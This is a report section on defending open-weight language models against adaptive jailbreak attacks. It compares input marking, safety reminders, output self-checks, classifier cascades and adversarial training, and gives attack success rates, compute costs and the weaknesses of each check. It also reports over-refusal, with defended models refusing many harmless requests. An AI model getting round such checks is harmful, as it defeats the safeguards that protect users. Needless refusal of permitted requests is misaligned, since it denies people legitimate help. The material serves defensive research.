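### Checking both the request and the answer

*A Layered Input-Output Defense for Open-Weight Language Models under Adaptive Jailbreak Attack* (Bayoumi, Razavi-Far and Hallaji, 2026) tested a defense that needs no training. Its input layer marks the user's message as data and reminds the model of its safety rules. Its output layer has the same model reread its answer in a new conversation and replace it with a refusal if the answer seems harmful.

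The team first tried 300 harmful requests once each, using fixed prompts. It then had another language model try each request up to ten times, revising its approach after every failure. The table shows how many requests got a harmful answer.

| Defense | Qwen, fixed prompts | Qwen, ten attempts | Llama, fixed prompts | Llama, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.0% | 74.3% | 21.7% | 47.7% |
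| Safety reminder only | 23.3% | 60.3% | 8.0% | 16.3% |
| Marking the message only | 20.3% | 56.7% | 7.0% | 31.3% |
| Input and output layers | 9.7% | 45.0% | 4.0% | 11.7% |

The layered defense had the lowest attack success rate in every column, but on Qwen, testing with fixed prompts made it look much more protective than it was. Repeated attempts explain most of the difference. In a sample of 100 requests to the defended Qwen, the attacker succeeded on 48 when it could read the replies and on 41 when it learned only that each attempt had failed. Ten independent tries with a 9.7% chance each would succeed at least once about 64% of the time, so an attacker could reach 45% just by trying repeatedly.

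The output layer cut Qwen's rate on fixed prompts from 18.3% to 9.7%, while using both input methods instead of one had gained only about two points. Bayoumi and colleagues suggest that the input methods fail together because both rely on the model following an added instruction. Their evidence is modest. Under repeated attack, the reminder failed on 73% of the requests that defeated the marking method, compared with 60% of all requests.

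The output layer also has a shared weakness, because a model that misclassifies a harmful answer as safe may both write it and approve it. The study did not test an adversarially trained model with a separately built output check, which would be closer to the combination the arithmetic supports.

### Defense in depth

Developers call using several protections together defense in depth. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of a safety-trained model with input and output filters and content monitoring. Adversarial training is one way to produce the safety-trained model. The report describes it as effective against misuse but notes that attacks still succeed. Dung and Mai note that OpenAI lists defense in depth among its core safety principles and that Google DeepMind uses it against misuse.

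How a system combines its checks determines which errors it reduces. Suppose two independent checks each miss 1% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 2% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Harmful requests missed | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse if either check flags the request | 0.01% | 3.96% |
| Refuse only if both checks flag it | 1.99% | 0.04% |

A cascade of checks is closer to the second rule, because anything the low-compute first check misses gets through. Bayoumi and colleagues abandoned an early design for this reason. Its first classifier classified 116 of the 300 harmful requests as safe, and those requests accounted for 73% of the successful attacks.

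Anthropic uses a cascade whose first check is deliberately sensitive. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a probe that reads the main model's internal activations during every conversation. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a separate language model trained as a classifier, and the final decision combines both scores. The probe's scores were less correlated with the classifier's than two classifiers' scores were with each other, and combining the probe with a classifier stopped more attacks than combining two classifiers. This fits Yang's finding that differently built checks work better together.

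In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system marked 0.05% of requests to be refused. People paid to attack it found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for an earlier system. The rate is lower, but at the earlier system's rate, 198,000 attempts would still turn up at most one weakness about 12% of the time.

### When each method costs more

Adversarial training adds computation mostly before release. If the search for attacks takes about two-thirds of the training computation, as He and colleagues estimate, it roughly triples the total. The trained model needs no more computation per answer than before, but the developer may have to repeat the training for each new model or kind of attack.

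An ensemble uses extra computation on every query. Suppose adversarial training takes 1,000 processor-hours and an ordinary answer takes one processor-second. A vote of five samples adds four processor-seconds per answer, so its extra computation exceeds that of the training after 900,000 answers, which a popular service would reach within a day.

Checks can take much less computation than votes. Bayoumi and colleagues' output layer reads the answer once and writes a single word. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes Anthropic's first version, which increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%. Later versions reduced this by examining less of the traffic closely. If the full classifier uses one unit of computation per conversation, a first check might use a third of a unit and pass on 10% of traffic. The average is then 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43 units. The probe uses almost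 no computation and passes on 5.5%, so the average is about 0.055 units, about an eighth as much.

Both methods can also add refusals. Adversarial training can make the model itself too cautious, and each check may block some harmless answers. Bayoumi and colleagues' defense raised refusals of safe requests that resemble harmful ones from 9.6% to 19.6% on Qwen and from 8.0% to 25.6% on Llama. The output layer caused only 16 of the 49 wrong refusals on Qwen and 4 of the 64 on Llama.

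Testing each component separately can underestimate how often the combined system refuses harmless requests. When Alotaibi and Ahmed tested the seven safeguards in their study one at a time, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one safeguard. The combined system refused 83, including 23 that no safeguard had refused alone, because some safeguards changed the prompt or the way the model generated its answer.
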